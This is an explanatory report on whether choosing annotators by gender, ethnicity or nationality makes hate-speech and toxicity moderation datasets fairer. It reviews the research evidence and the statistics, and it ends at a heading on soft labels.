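# Does choosing annotators by demographics make moderation datasets fairer?

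## What does it mean to choose annotators by demographics, and what would make a dataset fair?

Content moderation means deciding which posts a website or app keeps up, hides or removes. Large platforms leave much of this to classifiers, programs that label posts as, for example, "hateful", "toxic" or "acceptable". Developers train a classifier on posts that people, called annotators, have already labelled, and test it on other labelled posts. Many annotators are crowd workers, who are paid for each small task they complete on an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

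Annotators often disagree about what is hateful, and some dataset builders suspect that the disagreement follows lines of gender, ethnicity or nationality. They respond with demographic pre-selection, which means admitting people to a labelling task, or excluding them, based on such a trait. They hope to get labels that match an expert's or reflect the judgement of the target group, the people whom a post is about or attacks. Annotators who belong to the target group are called in-group annotators, and all others are out-group annotators. Doubters include Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), who warned in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* that pre-selection "without evidence could lead to further biases".

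### From a post to a trained classifier

Someone might reply to a woman who reports on economics, "Nobody needs a girl to explain interest rates." The reply can end up in a dataset only if the builders find it. In *Web(er) of Hate*, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages and found that the builders of 73 had searched by keyword. A search for slurs would miss this reply, which contains none. The builders of 26 datasets collected what people sent to particular pages, forums or recipients, and would have found the reply if the journalist were one of the recipients they chose.

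The builder then writes instructions, which can be a single question or many pages of rules. Wang and colleagues found no definition of hate speech for 23 of the 135 datasets.

When dataset builders divide the work among a pool of annotators, they most commonly assign two people to each post, and about five at most. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses two crowd-labelled datasets with somewhat more annotators per post, averaging about four for hate speech and six for toxicity. Those annotators rated posts on a scale, and the researchers converted every score above zero to "hateful" or "toxic", so the lowest positive score counts the same as the highest.

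If five annotators see the reply and three call it hateful, the majority label is "hateful" and the two dissenting labels are dropped. Builders of 48 datasets in the survey settled disagreements by simple majority. Others brought in extra annotators (27 datasets), held a meeting (eight) or discarded the disputed posts (nine). A builder can also keep the split as a soft label, here 60% hateful and 40% acceptable, though most datasets end up with a single answer.

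Training adjusts the classifier until it reproduces such labels over thousands of posts. The builder holds back some labelled posts for testing, and the majority label on each usually serves as the gold label, the one counted as correct. The choice of annotators therefore affects both training and testing. If the same pool labels both sets of posts, a classifier that has picked up the pool's leanings will score well because of them.

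Majority voting can also enlarge a difference between groups. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 70% of women and 30% of men would call the reply hateful. The majority of five randomly chosen women would then label it hateful about 84% of the time, compared with about 16% for five randomly chosen men. Voting would widen the gap between the groups from 40 percentage points to 67.

### The annotator's own view, or a written rule

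How much the choice of annotators matters depends on their instructions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguished descriptive labelling, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive labelling, in which they apply a written rule whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive labels work like a very detailed opinion survey, while prescriptive labels encode the one belief that the dataset's builder wrote into the guidelines. A company that enforces a content policy needs prescriptive labels, and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends them to anyone designing a moderation system.

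Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast by randomly splitting 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the criteria question with only a short definition. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.20 for the personal question, 0.78 with the detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition.

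In the control group, a short definition did not make annotators agree more, and they seem to have relied on their own views. A builder who supplies only a few lines of definition is probably collecting annotators' opinions, even if the builder believes they are applying a rule.

Many labelling studies report a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of the disagreement observed among annotators to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance and negative for systematic disagreement. It can be calculated for any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped posts. If annotators were told to apply a rule, a low value means that somebody misread the rule or that it is unclear, but if they were asked for their own views, the posts may divide people.

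Descriptive labelling records annotators' own views, so a different pool of annotators gives a different result. Röttger and colleagues therefore want dataset builders to name the population they mean to represent. They add that getting a representative spread of views on each post takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, far more than the two to five that most posts get.

Under prescriptive labelling, two people who understand the rule should give the same label, whoever they are. In practice, annotators use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps, and even the well-instructed group reached an agreement of only 0.78. So Röttger and colleagues recommend a varied group of annotators here too. Their experiment measured only agreement, and people can agree perfectly while applying a one-sided rule. Much of the demographic question is then about who wrote the guidelines and whom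 they consulted.

### Four ways of recruiting

An open call accepts anyone who responds. Who responds depends on the pay, the working hours and the marketplace's membership, and the dataset's builder may never find out who they are. Few open calls are completely open, though. Wang and colleagues found ten crowdsourced datasets whose builders had screened annotators by their approval rate on earlier tasks and by other data such as location. Filtering by location already selects annotators by where they live.

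If annotators were pre-selected on one trait, only women might label the interest-rate reply. Arora and colleagues came close to this in 2020 when they asked women journalists to label harassment aimed at them, which selected annotators by both gender and occupation. Röttger and colleagues mention this study alongside Talat's 2016 recruitment of feminist activists, but Talat selected people for a shared conviction and body of knowledge, which men can also have.

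With a diverse pool, the builder recruits annotators from several groups, often by setting quotas. The pool as a whole is then balanced, but the few people who see any given post may not be. If each post goes to five annotators drawn at random from a pool that is half women and half men, the split will be four to one or worse for three posts in eight.

Assignment by profile deals with that by choosing annotators separately for each post. The builder bases the choice on what is known about them, which can include their identity, attitudes, skills or past labels. The reply might go to three women and two men, or to the five people whose earlier labels on sexism came closest to an expert's. Nobody has to be excluded from the whole job, although some people may get fewer posts. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed a related software method called jury learning, in which a model predicts how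 a group of annotators with specified traits would judge a post.

### What "fair" can mean

Builders who select annotators usually say that they want fairer data. At least four aims go by that name:

- Equal error rates. The classifier wrongly flags acceptable posts (false positives) and misses harmful ones (false negatives) equally often, whichever group wrote the post or is its subject.
- Agreement with the people targeted. The labels match what members of the target group would say about posts that attack them.
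- Representation of the users affected. The annotators resemble the people who will live with the classifier's decisions.
- Equal access to the paid work. Nobody loses the chance to earn money from labelling because of a demographic trait.

These can conflict over a single post. Suppose the interest-rate reply appeared on a finance forum where one user in ten is a woman, and that, as in the invented figures, 70% of women and 30% of everyone else would call it hateful. Only 34% of all users would then call it hateful, so a large pool that mirrors the forum would label it acceptable, while a large pool of women would label it hateful. A builder who chose the first pool would represent the users but overrule most of the women. Choosing the second would mean siding with the people targeted, but also excluding nine users in ten from the paid work.

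Error rates cannot show which builder's dataset is fairer, because an error is a mismatch with the gold label and the two builders have different gold labels. A classifier that lets the reply through is correct by the mirror pool's labels but has produced a false negative by the women's. Any claim that selection reduced errors therefore assumes that one pool's labels are the right ones.

### What builders disclose about their annotators

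Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found no information about annotators' demographics for 78 of them (58%). Builders disclose age and gender most often, for 33 datasets each, followed by language for 32. They disclose education and location (including nationality) for 18 each, sexual orientation for six, and political leaning for three.

Failing to describe the annotators is most harmful for crowdsourced datasets, because an open call can produce a large pool that is either diverse or lopsided. Without a description, readers cannot tell which kind of pool labeled the data or compare its labels with those of a selected pool.

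### Human labels when language models moderate

Language models now do much of the work of moderation. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing half of all content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, by June 2026. The company aimed to have AI do more than 90% of the review work for certain content formats by the end of the year, according to *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some employees complained of wrongful removals and of systems that miss nuance, particularly outside English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans.

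Counting a model's mistakes requires gold labels, which people still supply. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), a benchmark built from posts on the social network Bluesky, two of the coauthors labelled every post by hand, and all the models were tested against their labels. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares the language model Haiku with human gold labels on about 1.25 million comments on news articles. Haiku caught 65% of the comments labelled toxic and flagged 19% of those labelled acceptable. Some of those mismatches are surely the model's errors, but others may depend on who the human annotators were, and the percentages don't distinguish between the two.

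*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a language model to label over a million items a day and estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Before a new measurement starts, the model has to pass a test on a gold set labelled by policy experts, and its results have to stay close to the majority vote of three human labels. After launch, people still label a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on fresh gold sets in case its behaviour or the content has drifted. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company scores both human moderators and models against an expert-made "Golden Set".

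This is prescriptive labelling, with annotators chosen for their knowledge of the policy, so demographics ought to matter less than in an opinion survey. They could still matter in borderline cases. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when one view in a thousand goes to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. When their experts examine such false positives, they find that most are borderline under the policy and few are harmless. In borderline cases, a written rule helps least and the label depends most on the annotator.

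## How well do gender and ethnicity predict the way a person labels?

Choosing annotators by demographics changes the labels only if people who share a trait label differently from people who don't. Large studies find differences between men and women that are usually small and sometimes too small to detect. They find that ethnic groups can differ more, depending on the kind of post. People of the same gender or ethnicity differ far more among themselves than the groups differ from each other, and on racist posts an annotator's beliefs about race predict their labels much better than either trait.

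### Splitting a rating into its parts

Researchers often study this question with a multilevel model, which treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + group effect + annotator effect + post effect + remainder

The group effect is the difference between the average for the annotator's group, such as women, and the overall average. The annotator effect is how much stricter or more lenient the annotator is than the rest of their group. The post effect is how much higher or lower annotators in general score this post than other posts. The remainder includes slips and personal reactions to one particular post.

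In an invented example on a toxicity scale from 1 to 5, the overall average is 3.0, with women 0.1 above it and men 0.1 below. One woman rates posts 0.5 lower than the average woman does, and the post she is rating scores 1.2 higher than the average post. The model's prediction is 3.0 + 0.1 − 0.5 + 1.2 = 3.8. She gives the post a 4, so the remainder is 0.2.

Each annotator rates many posts and each post has several annotators, so a researcher can separate an annotator's strictness from a post's nastiness and work out how much of the total variation comes from each part. Suppose the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 0.6 for annotator effects, 1.0 for post effects and 0.8 for the remainders. Squaring these gives variances of 0.36, 1.00 and 0.64. The group effects of plus and minus 0.1 add a variance of 0.01, so gender accounts for 0.01 of a total variance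 of 2.01, or about 0.5%.

If 1,000 women and 1,000 men rate the same 20 posts, the women's average will be about 0.2 higher, with a standard error (how much the gap would typically vary between samples) of about 0.03. The gap is about seven times its standard error, which is overwhelming statistical evidence of a difference. But a randomly chosen woman will be stricter than a randomly chosen man only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 50 women and 50 men, the same gap would usually not be statistically significant. The number of participants strongly affects significance, but not how well gender predicts one person's ratings, which depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread within each group.

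The dataset builder is in between, because each post needs several labels. With these numbers, five women would give a post a higher average than five men about 62% of the time, rising to about 92% with a hundred of each. So a small group effect can shift the average of a very large pool but be mostly lost in the two to five labels a post usually gets.

The simple model gives each group a single effect on labels for all posts. That is a big simplification for hate speech, because a group might label differently from everyone else only on posts about itself. Researchers can estimate a separate effect for each combination of group and type of post, or analyse each type of post on its own.

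### Who flags more comments

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) is the largest survey of annotators' traits in this report. It surveyed 17,280 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. The study counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or higher as a flag and estimated how much each trait changed the odds of flagging a random comment when the other traits stayed the same.

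Odds ratios are hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts them into percentages. For illustration, the conversion uses a comparison group that flags 30% of comments.

| Trait | Comparison group | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Men | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Conservative | Liberals | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
| Ethnic minority | Everyone else | 1.13 | 33% |
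| Parent | Non-parents | 1.33 | 36% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | People who have not | 1.48 | 39% |
| LGBTQ+ | Everyone else | 1.64 | 41% |
| Religion "very important" | Religion "not important" | 1.84 | 44% |

The sample is large enough that an ethnicity gap of less than three percentage points is statistically significant, but there is still no significant gap between women and men. Religion would be a better guide than gender or ethnicity for a dataset builder who wanted strict annotators.

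These averages cover a broad mix of comments, and the survey's "minority" category combines all ethnic minorities. If Black annotators, say, differed sharply from others on anti-Black comments alone, the overall figure would barely change.

### On racist posts, beliefs matter more than race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts of three types. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black speakers but also used by others), and five contained swearing but insulted no group. The participants then answered questions about seven attitudes. One set, the racist beliefs scale, measured resentment of racial minorities and denial that racial inequality exists.

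For the anti-Black posts, people who scored higher on that scale tended to give lower ratings. The correlation was −0.51 for offensiveness and −0.57 for racism, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring these correlations shows that the scale score was associated with 26% of the variation in people's average offensiveness ratings and 33% of the variation in their average racism ratings.

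Gender and race explained much less of the variation in ratings. Women found the anti-Black posts more offensive than men did by 0.32 standard deviations, which accounts for about 2.5% of the variance. Black participants rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. That gap is 0.30 standard deviations, or about 1% of the variance. The share is low partly because only 13% of the participants were Black. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random Black participant would find the posts more offensive than a random white participant about 58% of the time, much like in the invented example. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how *racist* they found the posts.

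The advantage of beliefs over demographics in predicting labels is probably somewhat inflated. One of the five posts played down anti-Black racism, and the scale measures a very similar attitude, so some of the correlation is nearly guaranteed. People also answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, and the rating may have influenced their answers. Some of the attitudes correlate strongly with demographics, so gender or race may affect labels partly through those attitudes.

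The pattern changed for the other posts. Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to rate African American English as more toxic than Black participants did, but found no significant difference. Traditionalism was the best predictor of how participants rated swearing, with a correlation of 0.25. Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but the swearing more offensive. Whether conservatives are strict annotators therefore depends on the type of post, and these opposite tendencies could cancel out in Kumar's mix of comments.

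In a second study, Sap and colleagues imitated an ordinary labelling job. They had 173 people rate 571 posts, with each post going to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Annotators with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, while neither gender nor race significantly predicted the ratings. Race again made no difference for posts in African American English, which conservatives rated as more offensive and more racist.

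Groups can also have similar averages and still rank the posts differently. Sap and colleagues compared these ratings with the scores of Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. For posts in African American English, the correlation between the scores and ratings of racism was 0.22 higher for women than for men, although gender had not predicted how high people's ratings were. They call this comparison a pilot study, so the result is tentative, but it is a reason to look beyond averages.

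*Do Women Perceive Hate Differently* (Wojatzki, Horsmann and colleagues, 2018) collected judgements from women and men on 400 assertions about women. The two groups judged the extreme cases consistently, so any gender difference is most likely to appear in the milder assertions. The researchers also asked whether people agreed with each assertion. Assertions counted as hate speech only when agreement with them was low. Here too, the labels were closely tied to people's opinions about the content.

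Beliefs do not always predict labels strongly, though. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to label 56 posts that had divided earlier annotators. The posts mentioned eight groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants, and participants also rated the competence and warmth of a typical member of each group. Each extra point for competence, on an eight-point scale, was associated with 3% more hate labels on posts mentioning that group, so moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would add only about 23%. Warmth ratings made no significant difference.

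### Do groups explain why a post divides people?

An average rating can hide disagreement. If half the annotators rate a comment 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, therefore measured polarisation with a score that is 0 when the ratings form a single peak and 1 when they form two separate peaks of equal height.

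The researchers illustrate the idea with a simulated misogynistic comment. Its polarisation is 0.62 across all annotators, but only 0.10 among the women and 0.37 among the men. Separating the annotators by gender removes much of the polarisation, so the disagreement must be largely between women and men. Any split could reduce polarisation by chance, so the researchers compare the real groups with random groups of the same sizes.

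The paper applies the method to Kumar's data, Sap's data and two sets of safety ratings for chatbot conversations (DICES-350 and DICES-990). Ethnicity was significant in Kumar's data and both DICES sets. Gender was significant in Sap's data and DICES-990. The paper's text also lists gender as significant in Kumar's data, but its full results mark neither women nor men as significant there.

It is unclear which groups disagreed with everyone else and which were divided internally. Under the printed formula, a positive score means that a group is more polarised internally than a random group, but the text gives it nearly the opposite meaning, that the group disagrees with the other annotators. apunim's *Module Documentation*, which accompanies the researchers' software, also describes a positive score as polarisation due to group differences, but that does not establish which calculation produced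 the published numbers.

Both the sign and the size of a group's score can change between datasets. African American annotators have a score of −0.04 in DICES-350 and +0.09 in DICES-990. On a scale from −1 to 1, women's score is 0.24 away from zero in Sap's data, while both gender scores in DICES-990 are within 0.03 of zero.

The significance test also looks lenient. As described, it compares a group's score with the average of 100 random splits. A score can differ significantly from that average and still be well within the range that random splits produce. The results are decent evidence that group differences exist in some datasets, but much weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that gender and ethnicity "consistently" cause polarisation.

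Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also tried every possible group of at least three annotators for each comment in Kumar's and Sap's data, where most comments have five or six ratings. For many comments, every group was still polarised, so no demographic question could have sorted those annotators into groups that agreed.

### How much of the variation is demographic?

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) fitted the multilevel model to sexism labels for English and Spanish tweets. Six annotators, from a pool of about 650 after exclusions, labelled each tweet "yes" or "no". For yes-or-no labels, the parts add up to the log-odds of a "yes" (a rescaled probability), and the remainder has a fixed variance of about 3.29.

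The paper reports that differences between tweets account for 92% of the variance, leaving 8% for demographics and residual error together. Its abstract goes further and assigns the whole 8% to demographics. The variances it prints lead to a different breakdown:

| Part | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Individual annotators | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Remainder | 3.29 | 8% |

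The 92% matches the sum of the first three rows, leaving a remainder of 8%. The demographic effects are not included in this total, so the 8% is neither their share nor an upper limit on it.

The estimated effects allow a rough check. Being a woman raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 0.055, which was not significant and would add far less than a hundredth of one percent to the variance in a pool that is half women. Being Black rather than white had a much larger effect, 1.70, but it could add at most about 2% to the variance, even if half the annotators were Black. Both effects are smaller than the standard deviation among individual annotators, which is 2.35. So although the paper's percentage does not hold up, its main conclusion does. The tweet matters most, followed by the individual annotator, and gender hardly matters.

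Where annotators live can outweigh the effect of their ethnicity. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of labelling a tweet as sexist, and Latino annotators had about half the odds. But people living in Africa had only 0.06 times the odds of people living in Europe. Multiplying 5.5 by 0.06 gives a Black annotator in Africa about a third of the odds of a white annotator in Europe, if their other traits are the same. A dataset builder who recruited Black annotators to catch more sexism could therefore catch less if those annotators lived in Africa.

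The small gender difference in the same data was not significant when Mohammadi and colleagues included effects for tweets and annotators in their model. When they instead treated every label as independent, women were significantly more likely than men to see sexism (p < 0.001). That analysis overstated the evidence for a difference, because the thousands of labels came from a few hundred people and so were not independent.

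Like the simple model, this one has a single gender effect for all tweets, so men and women could still disagree about particular kinds of sexism in ways that cancel out overall.

### From the group to the person

The ecological fallacy is inferring how one person behaves from the average of their group. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson. It gives the example that white annotators may label African American English as toxic more often on average, which does not mean that every white annotator does. To take an invented and extreme case, if 70% of women called a reply hateful, a builder who assumed that any given woman would do so would still be wrong three times in ten.

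Group averages can still help predict how a stranger will label. Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much they help by training a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, using a subset of Kumar's data with 5,002 annotators and 22,360 comments. They then added a component shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled annotators into random groups of the same sizes.

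None of the four traits significantly improved the predictions. The predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of toxic labels a model finds and the share of its toxic predictions that are right. F1 was also calculated for the non-toxic label, and the two results were averaged. Out of 100, the score for women's labels was 62.23 without group information, 62.25 with real gender groups and 62.41 with random groups. For men's labels, the scores in the same order were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63.

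The experiment did not include ethnicity, and it used each trait separately. It also used general toxic comments, but a group's annotators may differ most from others on posts about that group. For instance, Goyal and colleagues found in 2022 that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate attacks on LGBTQ people as more toxic than others do.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues filled some of these gaps. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the annotator's ID number.

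When the model had already seen other labels by the same people, the four traits improved its predictions. The annotators' identification numbers improved them much more, and adding the traits to the numbers brought no substantial further gain. When the model was tested on new annotators, the traits gave almost no improvement over the text alone. A builder who screens applicants by gender or ethnicity is also dealing with new annotators, because the builder has not yet seen any of their labels.

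The traits helped the model only with annotators it had seen in training because it had learned to recognise individuals and had learned little about how women or Black people label. The researchers found that the gains came mostly from annotators with a unique combination of traits, while people with common combinations saw no consistent or substantial gain. The intimacy data, for example, had only one Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so the four traits together identify her. It had 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with college degrees, whom the same traits cannot tell apart.

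### Does a fuller profile do better?

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* reaches the opposite conclusion, partly from the same Kumar data. It argues that single traits are too crude, and combines about eight of them, including education, politics, gender and race. It also fairly objects that the 2023 experiment trained a separate output for each annotator from only about 20 labels. In its main results, the best model with demographics has an F1 of 0.725 for hate speech and 0.645 for toxicity, compared with 0.415 and 0.486 for a text-only model.

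In that comparison, the text-only model learned from majority labels and the others from individual labels, so the gap may not be due to demographic information alone. The gap also depends on which software converts the text into numbers. With an alternative called RoBERTa, the text-only model scores 0.702 for hate speech and the best demographic model scores 0.710, a difference well within the variation between training runs. For toxicity, a clearer gap remains, at 0.613 against 0.645.

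Even that gap may not come from group patterns. The researchers tested the models on new posts but largely with the same annotators, and a profile of eight traits will single out more people than a profile of four, so the name-tag effect could produce the same improvement. The objection about scarce data does not explain why the 2025 experiment found so little benefit for new people, because that experiment did not use separate outputs for each annotator.

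In the model's internal map of annotators, an annotator's 50 nearest neighbours shared their level of education more than 2.5 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio was about 1.65 for gender and between 1.2 and 1.4 for race. But the model computes each position from the traits themselves, so people who share a trait tend to start out close together even if they label differently. The ratios also aren't comparable with each other. Two random annotators already share a gender about half the time, so the ratio for gender cannot go much above 2, while education has more categories, so its ratio can go higher.

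Fleisig and colleagues also found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions, while annotators' identification numbers made them worse. Orlikowski and colleagues, who found the reverse, acknowledge this result. A more direct test would have many members of each group label the same posts, including posts about their own group, and then have the model predict the labels of people it had never seen. The paper on the eight-trait model recommends part of this, asking that all annotators label a shared set that includes disputed posts.

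## Does selecting by nationality or residence capture how a community judges?

Cross-country studies come closer to a direct test, because they give the same posts to people from many places. In *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, Salminen, Veronesi and colleagues (2018) collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same social media comments from crowd workers in 50 countries. Scores differed significantly between countries, but they differed more between individuals. Later studies with more information about their annotators found similar results. Country usually has a small but real effect on labels, and the size of that effect depends partly on how the dataset's builder decides who belongs to a country.

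### How far apart are countries?

In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called CREHate from 1,580 English posts. Five annotators from each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled every post as hate or non-hate, and the majority in each country decided that country's label. The label was the same in all five countries for only 56.2% of the posts.

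Most of the disagreement between countries would have appeared between any two groups of five annotators, because the majority of five people is unstable even if they all come from the same place. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 labels, ignoring nationality. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, so nationality added about two percentage points of disagreement.

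Some pairs of countries differed by more than the average. Singapore and South Africa agreed on only 74.0% of posts, seven points below the random groups, while Australia and Britain agreed on 83.7%, more than the random groups did. Recruitment may explain part of Singapore's difference from the other countries, since the researchers recruited Singaporeans through a marketplace called Tictag, Americans through Mechanical Turk and everyone else through Prolific. The Singaporeans also agreed least among themselves (an alpha of 0.344, compared with 0.462 for the Americans), and a group with unstable majorities will tend to agree less with other groups.

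Some disagreements seem to come from gaps in local knowledge. One British comment contained a slur for Travellers, and Australia was the only country where most annotators did not label it as hate. But when two of the researchers coded the likely reasons for disagreement in 400 disputed posts, they most often chose sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics.

*D3CODE* (2024) starts from the objection that people in the same demographic group can hold very different values. Its dataset has offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) analysed these ratings together with participants' answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Ratings still differed by region after the researchers controlled for gender, age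 and socio-economic status. But participants' moral values mattered far more to their ratings than their region did, much as beliefs about race predicted labels better than race did in Sap's study.

### Passport, birthplace and address

A crowd-work marketplace has no filter for culture, so builders use a proxy, an easily recorded fact that stands in for the norms a person has absorbed. The four usual proxies are nationality, country of birth, current residence and longest residence. Each puts different people in the wrong place:

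| Proxy | Someone it wrongly lets in | Someone it wrongly keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | A person who inherited the passport and has never lived there | A settled immigrant without citizenship |
| Country of birth | A person who left as a baby | A person who arrived as a baby |
| Current residence | A person who moved there last month | A person who grew up there and left last month |
| Longest residence | A person who has spent 20 years there among other expatriates | A person who grew up there but has lived longer elsewhere |

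Selecting by residence can misclassify many people where much of the population is migrant. Davani and colleagues recruited by residence, and 291 of the 516 people in their "Arab Culture" region lived in the United Arab Emirates or Qatar, where most residents are foreigners. The study also required a high level of English, so quite a few of the 291 may not have been Arab. The same scheme puts Singapore in an "Indian Cultural Sphere", although most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent.

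Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* that workers with several nationalities may report the one that earns the highest wages on the marketplace. For example, someone who grew up in Lagos and has Nigerian and British passports can truthfully answer "British" if tasks for British workers pay more. The dataset builder would then treat them as someone raised in Britain.

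Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of longest residence or country of birth to current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have had time to adapt. They also prefer country of birth to nationality. To check this ranking, they used each proxy to assign annotators to a culture and compared how well the resulting models explained the ratings. They compared the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower score means a better balance between close fit and few parameters.

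In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of their own chatbot conversations, birthplace lowered the AIC by 7.3 points and residence by 4.2. In DIVE, which contains safety ratings of AI-generated images, birthplace lowered it by 7.5 points, while nationality raised it by 7.0, making it worse than ignoring culture. The paper cites a third dataset, NLPositionality, as confirming that longest residence beats current residence, but the difference was only 0.8 points and both models did worse than one without culture. There is therefore modest evidence for using birthplace, from two datasets, neither of which consists of social media posts, and almost none for using longest residence.

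### Three filters and nine annotators

Another option is to require several proxies at once, as Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) did in *What Majority Labels Hide*. They built MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, to record how people in each dialect's community judge sexism.

In a first pilot, annotators were screened by residence alone, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. One of these participants had a different nationality. Another was a national who was born outside the region and still lived outside it. That person should have failed the residence check, so the marketplace's record was probably wrong or out of date, which is a risk with any self-reported trait.

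Bazaid and Zubiaga then required nationality, country of birth and current residence all to match the dialect's country. This keeps out most people whom a single proxy would wrongly let in. But an Egyptian who was born in Cairo, grew up in Kuwait and has since moved back to Egypt would still pass all three checks, because none of them covers where a person has lived longest.

After three pilot rounds, the researchers chose three annotators for each dialect, two men and one woman, aged 20 to 31. The same nine people labelled the whole dataset.

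The screening produced careful annotators who knew the dialects. They averaged 98.3% on 450 hidden test comments with clear answers. They also identified comments in other dialects, and the researchers removed 739 of them. The annotators applied local norms that an outsider might have missed. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra often flagged religious advice about modesty as sexist, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. The researchers examined 35 such errors, and in 23 of them all three annotators had said the comment was not sexist.

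It is less clear how much of this came from the filters, because the paper gives no figures for the divergence in the pilot. People whose labels differ from the majority's are not necessarily outsiders or wrong. Excluding them makes a group more uniform, which is a drawback in a dataset meant to preserve disagreement.

Annotators who passed the same checks also disagreed a lot. One of the three Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of comments as sexist, and another labelled 55% of the same comments as sexist. That gap of 22 percentage points is larger than the gap of about 15 points between the Egyptian data, which had the lowest share of comments labelled sexist by majority (34.5%), and the Moroccan data, which had the highest (49.2%).

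A different choice of Moroccan annotators could therefore have changed the results. On the Moroccan test comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the two stricter annotators 83–85% of the time and with the most lenient one 73% of the time, so its measured accuracy depends on which annotator supplies the gold labels.

Three people are too few to represent a country, as Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge. If 40% of Egyptians would call a comment sexist, three randomly chosen Egyptians would produce a majority for "sexist" about 35% of the time. In MuDAS the same three people also labelled every Egyptian comment, so if they were unusually lenient, the labels would be lenient across the whole Egyptian dataset. Nobody over 31 labelled any comments, and neither did immigrants or Egyptians living abroad.

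Women were also the target group, but the two men in each trio could outvote the woman on every comment. The dataset may represent young residents of each country better than it reflects the judgments of the people targeted.

MuDAS also cannot yet show whether the three communities judge sexism differently, because each trio labelled only comments in its own dialect. The Egyptians called the fewest comments sexist and agreed with each other most often, but that could be because the Egyptian comments were milder, because Egyptians judge sexism differently or because of which three Egyptians were chosen. The researchers plan to have annotators label comments from the other dialects, and to recruit new Egyptians to relabel some of the Egyptian comments.

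### Do soft labels preserve the community's view?

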